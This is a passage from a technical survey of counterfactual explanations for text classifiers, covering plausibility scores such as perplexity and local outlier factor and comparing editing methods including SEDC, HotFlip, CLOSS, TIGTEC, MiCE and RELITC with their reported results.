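Gilo and Markovitch fine-tune GPT-2 on the dataset in question and accept a counterfactual if its loss under that model is at most 1.5 times the original's. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, this rule can allow a much larger increase in perplexity, especially when the original is itself implausible. An original with a perplexity of 60 has a loss of $\ln 60 \approx 4.1$, and 1.5 times that loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 465. The limit is about 89 for an original with a perplexity of 20, and about 2,800 for one with a perplexity of 200.

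### Density among real examples

Another way to judge plausibility is to count the real examples near the counterfactual. The *local outlier factor* (LOF) measures whether a point lies in an emptier region than its neighbours do. Researchers mostly apply it to tables of numbers. To use it on text, they first need an encoder to turn each text into a point.

Let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ real examples nearest to $x$, and let $d_k(z)$ be the distance from an example $z$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The local reachability density, $\text{lrd}$, is the inverse of the average distance from $x$ to its neighbours, where no distance counts as less than $d_k(z)$:

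$$\text{lrd}(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}\max\{d(x,z),\,d_k(z)\}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}\frac{\text{lrd}(z)}{\text{lrd}(x)}.$$

A value above 1 suggests that $x$ lies in a relatively sparse region, as *ElliCE* (2026) explains, and a value below 1 that it lies in a dense one. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, discard candidates beyond a threshold that is typically 1.5. (They write it as −1.5, because their software library reverses the sign.)

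*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) proposes a simpler version with $k=1$. It finds the real example $a$ that is nearest to the counterfactual, among those that belong to the target class and that the model labels correctly, and divides two distances:

$$P(x') = \frac{d(x',a)}{\min_{b\neq a} d(a,b)},$$

where $b$ ranges over the other such examples. If a counterfactual lies 0.3 from the nearest positive review, and that review lies 0.2 from the next positive review, then $P$ is 1.5. With text, any such score inherits the weaknesses of the encoder. If the encoder puts a sentence right next to its negation, a negative review can look at home among positive ones.

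The restriction to the target class is important. The overall density of a text adds up its density in every class, weighted by how common the class is:

$$p(x') = \sum_{y} P(y)\,p(x' \mid y).$$

A high overall density can come entirely from the class that the editor is trying to leave. For example, "John adored the film" is a common sentence but is rare among negative reviews. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore use $p(x' \mid y')$, the density given the target class, in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*. They warn that using overall density can lead to trivial or adversarial solutions.

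For text, one can estimate the class density by fine-tuning a language model on examples of the target class and computing perplexity with it. The choice of threshold still matters. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024), which works with tables, uses the median density of the training data. This is demanding, since about half of the real examples would fail it. Tan and colleagues point out that a high threshold can push the counterfactual further from the original or leave no reachable counterfactual.

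A strict class-density constraint can also make counterfactuals independent of the model they are meant to explain. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) proves that the closest counterfactuals above the density threshold are the same for every perfect classifier, so one could compute them from the data alone. Real classifiers make mistakes, as the paper acknowledges, but the result implies that if a filter only passes texts on which all good classifiers agree, the counterfactuals will mostly describe the task rather than the model. This is another reason to loosen the filter when auditing a model.

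### Caps, penalties and restricted candidates

Let $s(x')$ be any of these scores, arranged so that a higher value means a less plausible text. An editor can incorporate this score in three general ways.

A *hard cap* sets a limit $c$ and looks for the closest valid counterfactual within it:

$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x')=y',\;\; s(x') \leq c.$$

Gilo and Markovitch's limit of 1.5 on the loss ratio is a cap of this kind. So is the rule of Guerrero and Rojas, who write theirs as a penalty but make it infinite for outliers. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) uses a very strict cap. It replaces the social group named in a sentence with another, and keeps the new sentence only if GPT-2 rates it at least as likely as the original. A cap is easy to state and check, but it treats a candidate just over the limit like complete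 nonsense, and the editor may find no candidate within the limit. Gilo and Markovitch guard against finding nothing by starting from the closest training text that the classifier assigns to the target class and then trying to improve on it.

A *weighted penalty* adds the score to the distance, so that a large gain in plausibility can pay for a slightly larger edit:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') + w\,s(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x')=y'.$$

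The weight $w$ sets the tradeoff between edit size and plausibility. Penalties suit gradient-based methods because a penalty can give the optimiser a direction to move in while the candidate is still implausible. Wielopolski and colleagues turn their density threshold into a penalty for this reason, then give it a weight so large that it works almost like a cap on implausibility.

The editor can also *restrict the candidates* $C(x)$ that it proposes in the first place:

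$$\arg\min_{x' \in C(x)} d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x')=y'.$$

Gilo and Markovitch fine-tune a separate masked language model on each class. To replace a word, their program hides it, has the target class's model fill the gap, and keeps the suggestions that score at least half as high as the best one. The strictest restriction proposes only real texts from the dataset, which guarantees natural text but seldom a small edit. Restriction saves time because the explained model never runs on nonsense, but unlike a cap, it leaves no rejected flips to inspect. Words that fit their own gaps can also make an odd text when combined. One of Gilo and Markovitch's examples changes "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" to "never entertaining". Because of this, and because their program can also delete words, they apply the cap too.

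### A worked example with invented figures

The following example shows how much the choice matters. All its perplexities are invented. The original is "The acting was dull and the plot was thin", with 9 words and a perplexity of 60. Suppose a classifier labels it negative and labels all of these candidates positive:

- "The acting was and the plot was thin", which deletes "dull". Its distance is 1/9 and its perplexity is 600.
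- "The acting was superb and the plot was gripping", with a distance of 2/9 and a perplexity of 66.
- "A superb film from start to finish". It shares no word with the original, so its distance is 1.0, and its perplexity is 30.

An editor that minimises distance alone returns the deletion, which is not a sentence. Now add a weighted penalty for perplexity relative to the original:

$$\text{cost}(x') = d_{\text{lev}}(x,x') + w \ln\frac{\text{PPL}(x')}{60}.$$

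The logarithm is about 2.30 for the deletion, 0.095 for the two-word edit and −0.69 for the rewrite. The table gives the cost at three weights, with the lowest cost in each column in bold.

| Candidate | $w=0.02$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "dull" | **0.16** | 1.26 | 3.56 |
| Change two words | 0.22 | **0.27** | 0.37 |
| Rewrite everything | 0.99 | 0.65 | **−0.04** |

Setting two costs equal gives the weight at which the winner changes. The deletion and the two-word edit tie when

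$$\tfrac{1}{9} + 2.30\,w = \tfrac{2}{9} + 0.095\,w,$$

which gives $w \approx 0.05$. The two-word edit and the rewrite tie when $\tfrac{2}{9} + 0.095\,w = 1 - 0.69\,w$, at $w \approx 0.99$. The sensible edit therefore wins between about 0.05 and 0.99. At $w = 0.5$, halving the perplexity is worth a distance of 0.35, or about three of the nine words. Near the upper limit it is worth about six words, and the editor starts to throw the original away.

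The rewrite wins at high weights because its perplexity is below the original's, which makes its penalty negative. It earns a reward for being more predictable than the text it is supposed to explain. A floor at zero removes the reward:

$$\text{cost}(x') = d_{\text{lev}}(x,x') + w\,\max\left\{0,\; \ln\frac{\text{PPL}(x')}{60}\right\}.$$

The rewrite now has a loss of 1.0 at every weight. At $w=1.5$ the two-word edit still has a much lower loss, 0.37, but its penalty grows with the weight, and above $w \approx 8.2$ the rewrite would again have the lower loss. A tolerance prevents this. If the penalty starts only when perplexity exceeds 72, which is 20% above the original's, the two-word edit has a loss of 0.22 at every weight, always below the rewrite's. Wielopolski and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both floor their density penalties in this way, so a candidate gains nothing from being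 more plausible than the threshold requires.

A hard cap gives the same answer here with less tuning. Any perplexity limit from 66 to just under 600 excludes the deletion and leaves the two-word edit as the closest candidate. Gilo and Markovitch's limit on the loss ratio would also exclude the deletion, but only narrowly, because the deletion's ratio is 1.56. But a perplexity cap of 60, which requires the counterfactual to be at least as predictable as the original, would leave only the complete rewrite. An editor that can only swap one adjective for another could not produce the deletion or the rewrite, so it would need no score to exclude them.

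### What perplexity misses

The invented rewrite got a low perplexity because "from start to finish" is a stock phrase. Real language models also give low perplexity to far worse text. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built four untrained text generators that can't write a coherent sentence. One repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order. Its output had a perplexity of 19.6 under a large version of GPT-2, close to the 17.1 of real text from the same corpus. On a different corpus, a list of only 64 tokens scored 29.4, lower than the 56.9 of real text. Researchers often check separately that the words in a text are varied, but the 400-token list passes this check because it is more varied than real text by the usual measure.

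Repetition can also lower perplexity, even when it makes the text worse. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) repeated the last five tokens of 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles three times. This made every passage worse, but perplexity rose in fewer than 1% of cases. Removing only the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169 to 280.

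Length affects perplexity even though the formula divides by it, because the model has little context for predicting the first few tokens. In the same experiments, most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and values became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77 and 188 separately but 61 when joined. An editor could therefore lower a short review's perplexity by adding a sentence. For nine-word reviews like the one above, a difference of 60 to 66 would mean very little.

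The figure also depends on the scoring model. *Ask a Local* (2025) lists tokenisation, architecture and training data as reasons why perplexities from different models are not comparable. Tokenisation alone can change the result a great deal. Suppose two models give a sentence exactly the same total probability, but one splits it into 9 tokens and the other into 12. If the first reports a perplexity of 60, the second reports about 22. A partial remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser:

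$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{\text{number of bytes}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) cites earlier work that found this only partly corrects for different vocabularies and recommended a fixed vocabulary instead. For counterfactuals, it is safest to score the original and every candidate with the same model and to compare only those scores. The scoring model's training data should also resemble that of the model being explained. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, so without fine-tuning its scores measure how much a text resembles a web page, which is a poor guide to how much it resembles the training data of a company-report classifier.

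Perplexity doesn't measure whether a text could be true, even when the scoring model is well chosen. Changing "Profit fell from $5m to $3m" to "Profit rose from $5m to $3m" swaps one common verb for another and may hardly affect perplexity, but the new sentence contradicts itself. A reader would have trouble telling whether the verb or the contradiction changed the classifier's output.

Low perplexity also does not show that a text belongs to the right domain, since a fluent weather forecast is not a plausible film review. Gilo and Markovitch tested this by asking people to rate 50 original texts and their counterfactuals from 1 (not a film review) to 5 (a film review). The originals averaged 3.66 and the counterfactuals 3.33. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few texts the test could easily have missed a real drop. Human ratings are a useful check on the other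 scores too. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared a range of standard metrics with human ratings on three datasets and found correlations that were generally weak and varied strongly between datasets.

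## Searching over deletions and word replacements

An editor has to generate candidate counterfactuals before measures of edit size and plausibility can rank them. The simplest approach is to delete or replace single words and search over combinations of these edits. Most of the experiments below date from 2021 to 2024 and test explanations of BERT-like classifiers, which are tiny by current standards. The failure rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments still show what methods give up to make their edits sparse and plausible.

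### Deleting words

*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) introduced the deletion method SEDC. Its case study concerns advertisers who don't want their ads on objectionable web pages. A classifier decides which pages to block, and staff have to be able to say why it blocked a particular one. Martens and Provost define an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the label. For one page labelled as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which would explain why "welcome" is in the set.

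SEDC finds such sets with a best-first search:

1. Remove each distinct word in turn and run the classifier on the rest. Any word whose removal changes the label is an explanation by itself.
2. If no single word is enough, take the word whose removal lowered the score for the current label most. Pair it with each of the other words and test the pairs.
3. Keep extending whichever set has lowered the score most so far, one word at a time, until the label changes. Skip any set that contains an explanation already found.

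A page with 200 distinct words has about 82 billion possible sets of six. If the best set at each size leads directly to an explanation, SEDC finds a six-word explanation in fewer than 1,200 runs of the classifier.

The explanations are short because the search removes the most influential words first. Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. In the review "The cast was superb and the story moved me, but it was slow", suppose "superb" has a weight of 2, "moved" 1.5, "slow" −1 and every other word 0. The total is 2.5. Removing "superb" leaves 0.5, which is still positive, and removing "moved" as well leaves −1. Removing any single word is not enough, so two is the minimum. For any classifier that adds up word weights, removing the largest contributions first gives the smallest set. In a neural network, the effect of one word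 depends on the others, so the search can miss a smaller set or return a set that includes an unnecessary word.

The text that remains is "The cast was and the story me, but it was slow." A classifier that ignores word order is hardly affected, since it only receives a list of words with two missing. But a model like BERT uses word order, and its training data contained almost nothing like this. Gilo and Markovitch (2022), in *Anytime Generation of Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, don't count the output of such methods as counterfactuals in the usual sense, because it is a list of important words rather than a complete text of the other class.

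Deletion also can't explain a label that depends on the absence of words. It can explain why a page was labelled as adult content, but an ordinary page gets its label because it lacks certain words, and deleting more words won't change that. SEDC is still useful as a simple baseline, including for models of code.

### Masking parts of a prompt

Provost is also an author of *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (January 2026), which extends the deletion approach to systems that generate text. A classifier labels the output, but the label can change from one run to the next even if the prompt isn't edited. When the researchers gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, most of the stories were negative and some were positive.

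They therefore explain a score computed over many runs. If $o_1,\dots,o_m$ are the outputs of $m$ runs on the prompt $x$, and $c$ is the classifier's score for one output, the score could be the average

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c(o_j).$$

An explanation is a set of words or sentences whose removal from the prompt makes $F$ cross a threshold, where removing only part of the set would not. In the dog example, removing "horrible" raises the average sentiment above zero. GPT-2 still writes a good number of negative stories from the edited prompt, so a user who wants almost none needs a different score, such as the share of very negative stories, which would give a different explanation or none.

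The method replaces words with underscores instead of deleting them, to indicate to the model that something is there but hidden. It masks each word separately and accepts every word that is enough by itself. It then tries combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, until it has five explanations or 60 seconds have passed. Each candidate takes 10 runs of the model, or 100 when the property is toxicity, which is rare.

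The researchers tested this on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. The explanations for politically slanted and toxic output were very sparse, averaging between 1.04 and 1.15 words. When the prompts were long and the method masked whole sentences, the explanations averaged about 2.2 sentences.

Some of these short explanations are hard to interpret. OLMo's continuation of the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" was right-leaning in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" reduced this to 0, which makes sense, but masking "to" reduced it to 1. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the underscore in the middle of the headline caused the drop, in which case we learn little about the word "to" from the explanation. Masking thus has the same weakness as deletion, though possibly to a lesser degree.

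Chance matters more when the score starts near the threshold. Another prompt led OLMo to write toxic text in 6 of 100 runs, and the threshold was 5. If the true rate were 6% and masking a word had no effect, the masked prompt would still score below 5 about 28% of the time. Masking the words that the method reported for this prompt gave scores of 0 or 1, which is more convincing. Repeating the test with fresh runs would be sensible for borderline words.

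The best evidence that the reported words matter comes from replacing them. The researchers selected 100 new headlines rich in the 20 words that appeared disproportionately often in OLMo's explanations. Continuations of these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. When the researchers replaced the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the share fell to 31.4%. The edited headlines contained no underscores, so a reaction to gaps can't explain the drop. A similar test on sentences was less convincing. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered an average negativity score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31.

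### Replacing words for maximum effect

Replacement can keep a text grammatical, but it offers far more candidates than deletion. HotFlip, which Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 as a way to make adversarial examples, uses gradients to rank them. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $e_v$ that of a possible replacement $v$, the estimated gain in the probability of the target label is

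$$\Delta_{i \to v} \approx (e_v - e_i)\cdot \nabla_{e_i}\, p(y' \mid x).$$

Moving the embedding along the gradient raises the probability fastest, and the dot product of the gradient and the change in embedding measures how far a replacement moves it in that direction. Computing the gradients once is enough to score all 600,000 single replacements in a 20-token sentence. HotFlip then uses beam search to combine the highest-scoring replacements.

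The formula doesn't measure whether $v$ fits with the words around it. If "refund" moves the classifier's output further than "hated" does, HotFlip will rank "John refund the film" above "John hated the film".

Pope and Fern used HotFlip as a baseline for their own method, CLOSS. HotFlip's recommended settings were designed for changing single characters and performed poorly on whole tokens, so Pope and Fern also tested a tuned version. It keeps 100 candidates in the beam instead of 10, and candidates that branch from the same text must edit different positions.

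### How CLOSS works

CLOSS also uses gradients, but a language model proposes the words. It has four steps.

*Optimising the embeddings.* CLOSS starts from the embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$ of the original tokens and adjusts them to produce the target label:

$$\min_{e'_1,\dots,e'_n} \; -\log p(y' \mid e'_1,\dots,e'_n) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert e'_j - e_j \rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when the classifier gives the target label a high probability. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute changes in all the embedding values. Its slope stays the same however small a change becomes, which favours leaving most tokens alone and moving a few further. A squared penalty would be tiny for small changes, so the optimiser could move every token slightly.

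*Turning embeddings into words.* CLOSS passes the optimised embeddings through the classifier's network and then through a language-modelling head, a final layer that scores every token in the vocabulary for each position. Pope and Fern retrain this head because training the classifier has changed the network beneath it. After each of the 30 optimisation steps, CLOSS adds the highest-scoring new token for each position to a list, so every position ends up with 30 candidates. The early candidates come from embeddings that are still close to the original text.

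*Estimating the value of combined edits.* A replacement may do little alone but a lot together with another. In one example, CLOSS changes "Excellent documentary that still manages to shock" to "Very pathetic that still manages to shock", and the effect of each new word seems to depend on the other. CLOSS measures such effects with Shapley values, which come from game theory and express how much a player adds to a team on average. Here the players are replacements. If $V(L)$ is how far a set $L$ of replacements moves the classifier towards the target label, the value of a replacement $s$ is

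$$\text{SV}(s) = \operatorname*{mean}_{L \ni s} V(L) - \operatorname*{mean}_{L \not\ni s} V(L).$$

The first average covers the tested sets that include $s$, and the second covers those that don't.

Testing every set would take too long, so CLOSS considers only the positions with the highest gradient scores and tests random sets of equal size. If a text has 40 tokens and the user allows changes to 15% of them, CLOSS keeps 6 positions, which gives 180 candidate replacements, and tests them in sets of 3. To test each replacement five times on average, it needs $180 \times 5 / 3 = 300$ runs of the classifier. Longer texts also need 300 runs, because the set size grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

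*Building the counterfactual.* A beam search starts from the original text and adds one replacement per round, trying those with the highest Shapley values first. It ranks the results by

$$p(y' \mid x') - \frac{k}{n},$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens have changed, and keeps the best 15. It stops as soon as a candidate flips the label, or fails when it reaches the 15% cap.

As Pope and Fern describe the search, the subtraction can't reward sparsity because it can't affect the ranking. All candidates in a round contain the same number of replacements, so each loses the same amount. CLOSS makes few edits because it adds them one at a time and stops at the first success.

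### What the constraints cost

Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on 1,000 IMDB film reviews of up to 100 words, using it to explain a classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with the same basic design. The table gives the results with the 15% cap, including those for two weakened versions of CLOSS. BERT-Attack, another method for making adversarial examples, takes its replacement words from BERT. Pope and Fern removed BERT-Attack's rules for preserving the original meaning.

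| Method | Failures | Tokens changed | Perplexity (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72.4 |
| HotFlip, recommended settings | 37.0% | 6.5% | 145 |
| HotFlip, tuned | 7.1% | 5.1% | 122 |
| BERT-Attack, without its rules | 6.3% | 4.4% | 78.2 |
| CLOSS without optimised embeddings | 7.3% | 3.3% | 63.3 |
| CLOSS without Shapley values | 9.4% | 5.7% | 84.5 |

CLOSS changed about two words per review on average, and its texts were much more predictable than HotFlip's. The last two columns cover only successful counterfactuals, so methods that fail more often probably score better because difficult reviews are left out. On a second task, where the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question, tuned HotFlip failed less often than CLOSS (3.4% against 5.1%), though its texts again had higher perplexity. CLOSS also ran the classifier about 560 times per film review, compared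 with about 300 for tuned HotFlip.

The version without optimised embeddings takes its candidates from a language model that has only processed the original text, so they fit the context better but are less likely to change the label. Perplexity falls from 72.4 to 63.3, but failures rise from 4.2% to 7.3% of reviews. Pope and Fern suggest using this version when natural text is critical. Removing the Shapley values worsens validity, sparsity and fluency, so a better search can improve all three at the same time.

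Pope and Fern also varied the cap on edits from 10% to 50%, and higher caps led to fewer failures but higher perplexity for all the methods they compared. With the cap at 15%, raising the number of candidates per position from 30 to 300 reduced CLOSS's failures on these reviews from 4.2% to 0.4%. Nearly every review therefore had a valid counterfactual within the cap, so the cap accounts for very few of the default search's failures. Pope and Fern don't report the perplexity of the additional successes, but it may well be higher, since a language model's 300th choice for a position seldom fits as well as its 30th.

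Rules that keep the meaning close to the original can raise the failure rate far more. They typically require a high similarity score or a replacement with the same part of speech. BAE, another adversarial method that takes its replacement words from BERT, failed on 69.4% of the reviews with its usual rules and on 16.6% without them. Such rules are meant to keep the correct answer unchanged, so they hinder edits that should turn praise into criticism.

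Pope and Fern also asked eight people to rank counterfactuals for 100 reviews by grammatical correctness. CLOSS ranked best, with an average of 1.54, followed by BERT-Attack at 1.68 and tuned HotFlip at 2.50. But CLOSS still produced some very odd texts, such as changing "I loved this mini series" to "I lovedoo mini series". It cannot delete words, so it sometimes removes one by merging it into a non-word, and the result is no better than SEDC's.

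Some of the grammatical edits reveal weaknesses in the classifiers. In a glowing review of an episode of *Columbo*, CLOSS changed "one of the best Columbo episodes ever" to "one of the worst", and the label became negative although the rest of the review was still praise. In the question task, it changed "commentators" to "agreements" in a question about who commentated on the Super Bowl. The new question makes no sense, but the classifier now judged that the passage, which contains the word "agreement", answered it. This edit is good evidence that the classifier relies on matching words, but a strict plausibility filter would probably have rejected it. McAleese and Keane later compared CLOSS with newer methods, including prompted language models.

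### Letting the user set the cost

CLOSS always counts changed tokens, so a user who cares more about preserving meaning than wording would have to redesign it. Gilo and Markovitch's program, called ACE-TXT in 2022 and TCE-SEARCH in the 2024 version, treats the distance as a setting. It ranks candidates by

$$(1-w)\,d(x,x') + w\,h(x'), \qquad h(x') = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\tau - p(y' \mid x')}{\tau}\right\}.$$

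The user chooses the distance $d$ and the probability $\tau$ that the target label must reach, and $h$ measures how far the candidate is from that probability. The weight $w$ starts at 1, so the first search tries to flip the label with any available edit. The program halves $w$ and searches again, which gives distance more influence each time. It keeps the closest counterfactual found so far and can return it whenever the user wants to stop.

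Most of the benefit of the extra time comes early. With a random forest as the explained model, Gilo and Markovitch measured an average distance of 0.66 on sentences from film reviews after 100 calls to the language models. The distance was 0.09 after 500 calls and only slightly lower after 2,000. The program tries words suggested by a masked language model, as well as words that are unusually common in the target class and have the right part of speech. For classifying film plots as drama or comedy, adding this second group of words reduced the average distance after 2,000 calls from 0.57 to 0.20.

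The 2022 version could only replace words, while the 2024 version can also insert and delete them. Human raters gave the 2022 version's counterfactuals an average of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 3.33 for the 2024 version. Each survey used only 50 texts, so the difference could be due to chance.

Gilo and Markovitch compared the 2024 version of their program with Ross and colleagues' editor on reviews of restaurants and other businesses, using texts of up to 256 words and a limit of 2,000 calls. Their program's counterfactuals were closer to the original reviews by cosine distance (0.066 against 0.084) and tree edit distance (0.121 against 0.351), but much further away by Levenshtein distance (0.56 against 0.27). The distance can be adjusted without retraining, but the search may not find the closest text in the time available, especially when the text is long.

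TIGTEC, by Bhan and colleagues, puts validity and closeness into a single cost:

$$\text{cost}(x') = -\,p(y' \mid x') + \alpha\, d_{\cos}(x,x').$$

The user chooses $\alpha$, and a higher value favours texts closer in meaning to the original. The TIGTEC paper recommends 0.3 for film reviews, which makes the distance term weak. If cosine similarity drops from 0.95 to 0.85, $d_{\cos}$ rises by 0.05 and the cost function by only 0.015, so a gain of 1.5 percentage points in the target label's probability offsets this. The choice of which words to edit probably does more to keep the text close to the original. In tests, TIGTEC changed 9.4% of words on average when it picked them at random, but only 4.2% when it used the classifier's attention weights, which indicate how much the network draws on each token.

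TIGTEC limits the candidates to the masked language model's top suggestions, usually 50 per position, rather than including plausibility in its cost function. It also rejects counterfactuals that only just flip the label. With two labels and the recommended margin of 0.15, the target label needs a probability of at least 0.65.

Bhan and colleagues compared TIGTEC with CLOSS on 1,000 short IMDB reviews, using a classifier based on a compressed version of BERT. TIGTEC succeeded on 98.2% of the reviews and CLOSS on 97.3%. TIGTEC changed more of the words (4.2%, against 2.3% for CLOSS), but its text was more fluent, with perplexity rising by about 25% rather than about 47%. The comparison slightly favours TIGTEC, because it generated three counterfactuals per review and the researchers used the one closest in meaning.

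On the harder task of telling horror films from comedies, TIGTEC changed 8.8% of the words and succeeded 88.4% of the time, even with a smaller margin. In one horror synopsis, it changed "hallucinations" of strange-looking dogs to "adventures" of puppy dogs and made an evil child "eccentric". The classifier classified this as a comedy, although the child still smashes a mirror on the heroine's head. The new words fit their immediate context, but a search that replaces one token at a time is poorly suited to rewriting the scene around them.

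## Training a model to rewrite the text

A search that replaces one token at a time can't reach some ordinary counterfactuals. For example, in Robeer and colleagues' sentence about the police, changing "I loved how" to "I didn't like how" replaces one word with two. Replacing "loved" with "didn't" first gives "I didn't how the police helped me", which is not a sentence. A search that checked plausibility after every edit would discard this text and never reach the counterfactual.

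Some changes also have to be consistent with each other across a text. Ross and colleagues use a passage in which Mark goes up in George's small plane, comes down shaking, and thanks him for "those two trips", joking that the one flight was both his first and his last. The model being explained wrongly answers that Mark went up twice. The counterfactual that corrects this answer changes "trips" to "tricks" in both Mark's thanks and George's surprised reply. If only one of them changed, George would be repeating something Mark never said.

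### How MiCE works

MiCE, an editor by Ross and colleagues, makes such changes by hiding many words and refilling them together. It uses T5, a language model that can fill a gap with any number of words, whereas BERT puts one token in each gap.

*Training the editor.* MiCE ranks the tokens of each training text by gradient attribution and hides between 20% and 55% of them, starting with the highest scores. Adjacent hidden tokens become a single gap. MiCE then writes the text's label $y$ in front of the masked text $\tilde{x}$ and trains T5 to restore the missing words:

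$$\min_\theta \; -\log p_\theta(\text{hidden words} \mid y, \tilde{x}).$$

Given the label "negative" and the text "The acting was ___ and the plot was ___", T5 learns to fill the blanks with "dull" and "thin". Gradient attribution selects the words to mask and tends to pick ones that matter for the label, so T5 is trained to predict the kind of words that a counterfactual needs to change.

To edit a new text, MiCE again hides the highest-scoring tokens, but puts the target label, such as "positive", in front. T5 fills the gaps to suit that label, and MiCE samples 15 versions and runs the explained model on each. A binary search between 0 and 55% looks for the smallest share of hidden tokens that flips the label. It starts at 27.5%, then tries 13.75% if any version flips the label and 41.25% if none does, continuing for four levels in all. If no version has flipped the label by then, a beam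 search carries the three most promising texts into another round, with a maximum of three rounds.

A round that starts from three texts takes $3 \times 4 \times 15 = 180$ runs of T5 and 180 runs of the model being explained. An average film review takes about 15 seconds. The binary search assumes that if hiding a certain share of the text works, hiding more would work too. This assumption can fail because T5's outputs are random samples, and the search may then miss a smaller edit. Ross and colleagues also point out that part of an edit might have been enough to flip the label, but that checking this would have taken too much computation.

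### What the label is worth

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on 5,000 IMDB film reviews, using it to explain a RoBERTa classifier. They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. The last column is the loss ratio, which is 1.0 when the edited text is as predictable as the original.

| Version | Flip rate | Words changed | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.000 | 17.3% | 0.981 |
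| Random masks in training | 1.000 | 25.7% | 0.958 |
| Label in training only | 0.999 | 32.7% | 0.968 |
| Label in editing only | 0.997 | 36.2% | 0.967 |
| No label at either stage | 0.994 | 36.9% | 0.966 |
| No fine-tuning | 0.995 | 36.0% | 0.960 |

Every version of the editor flips the prediction for nearly every review, because the search can keep masking more text and drawing more samples, but some versions have to change more of the text than others. An editor that doesn't use the target label fills the gaps to suit the surrounding words, which are mostly negative in a negative review, so it probably succeeds only when the mask has removed most of those words. An editor that has learned which words go with "positive" can go against the context, so it needs less of the text masked.

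The table also shows that fine-tuning on film reviews without labels does not make the edits smaller (36.9%, against 36.0% with no fine-tuning). Supplying the label only at the editing stage hardly helps either, since T5 has not been trained to use it. Random masks make the training less effective because they often hide words like "the" and "was", which do not differ between positive and negative reviews.

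MiCE made larger edits on harder tasks. It changed 26.1% of the words in newsgroup posts with six possible topics and 33.1% in reading-comprehension passages, where it also failed on 8.5% of inputs.

The loss ratio of 0.981 may make the edits look more fluent than they are, because Ross and colleagues scored fluency with T5, the model they had built the editor from. In *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023) suspect this kind of bias in their own BERT baselines, which fill gaps with the same model that later scores the text. Edits do less well when independent models score them. In Treviso, Ross and colleagues' *CREST* (2023), the original film reviews had a perplexity of 66.5 under GPT-2, while edits from a smaller MiCE editor had 76.7.

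### Comparison with human edits

Other researchers had already asked people to reverse the verdict of some IMDB reviews with small edits. Ross and colleagues compared these edits with MiCE's on the 76 reviews where the human edit also flipped their classifier's prediction. People changed 14.9% of the words, with a loss ratio of 1.01, and MiCE changed 17.9%, with a loss ratio of 0.949. MiCE edited only 29.8% of the words that people edited.

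The edits are therefore about the same size but mostly in different places. This difference is not in itself a fault, because the people were trying to change the correct answer, while MiCE searches for any edit that changes the classifier's answer. A long review can be edited in many ways to do either.

In one review of a wartime film, MiCE changed only the closing score, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched to negative, although the rest of the review was still warm. To find out whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues took the 902 reviews where MiCE had changed at most 5% of the words and identified the tokens it had removed or inserted unusually often. When the target was negative, "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" were among the tokens most often removed, and "4", "awful" and "annoying" were among those most often inserted. The counts confirmed that the classifier had learned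 to rely on scores, which sometimes outweighed the rest of the review.

### Choosing the gaps and the order of filling

Betti and colleagues keep most of MiCE's design in their editor, RELITC, but replace T5 with BERT and fill one gap at a time. The order matters because each new word becomes context for the rest, and $n$ gaps have $n!$ possible orders. RELITC computes the entropy of BERT's predictions for each gap $i$,

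$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v)\log p_i(v),$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$. It fills the gap with the lowest entropy, where BERT is most certain, and then recomputes the others. In "a ___ film from ___ to finish", it would put in "start" before it chose the adjective. On Yelp reviews, this brought the loss ratio down from 1.075 with left-to-right filling to 1.046.

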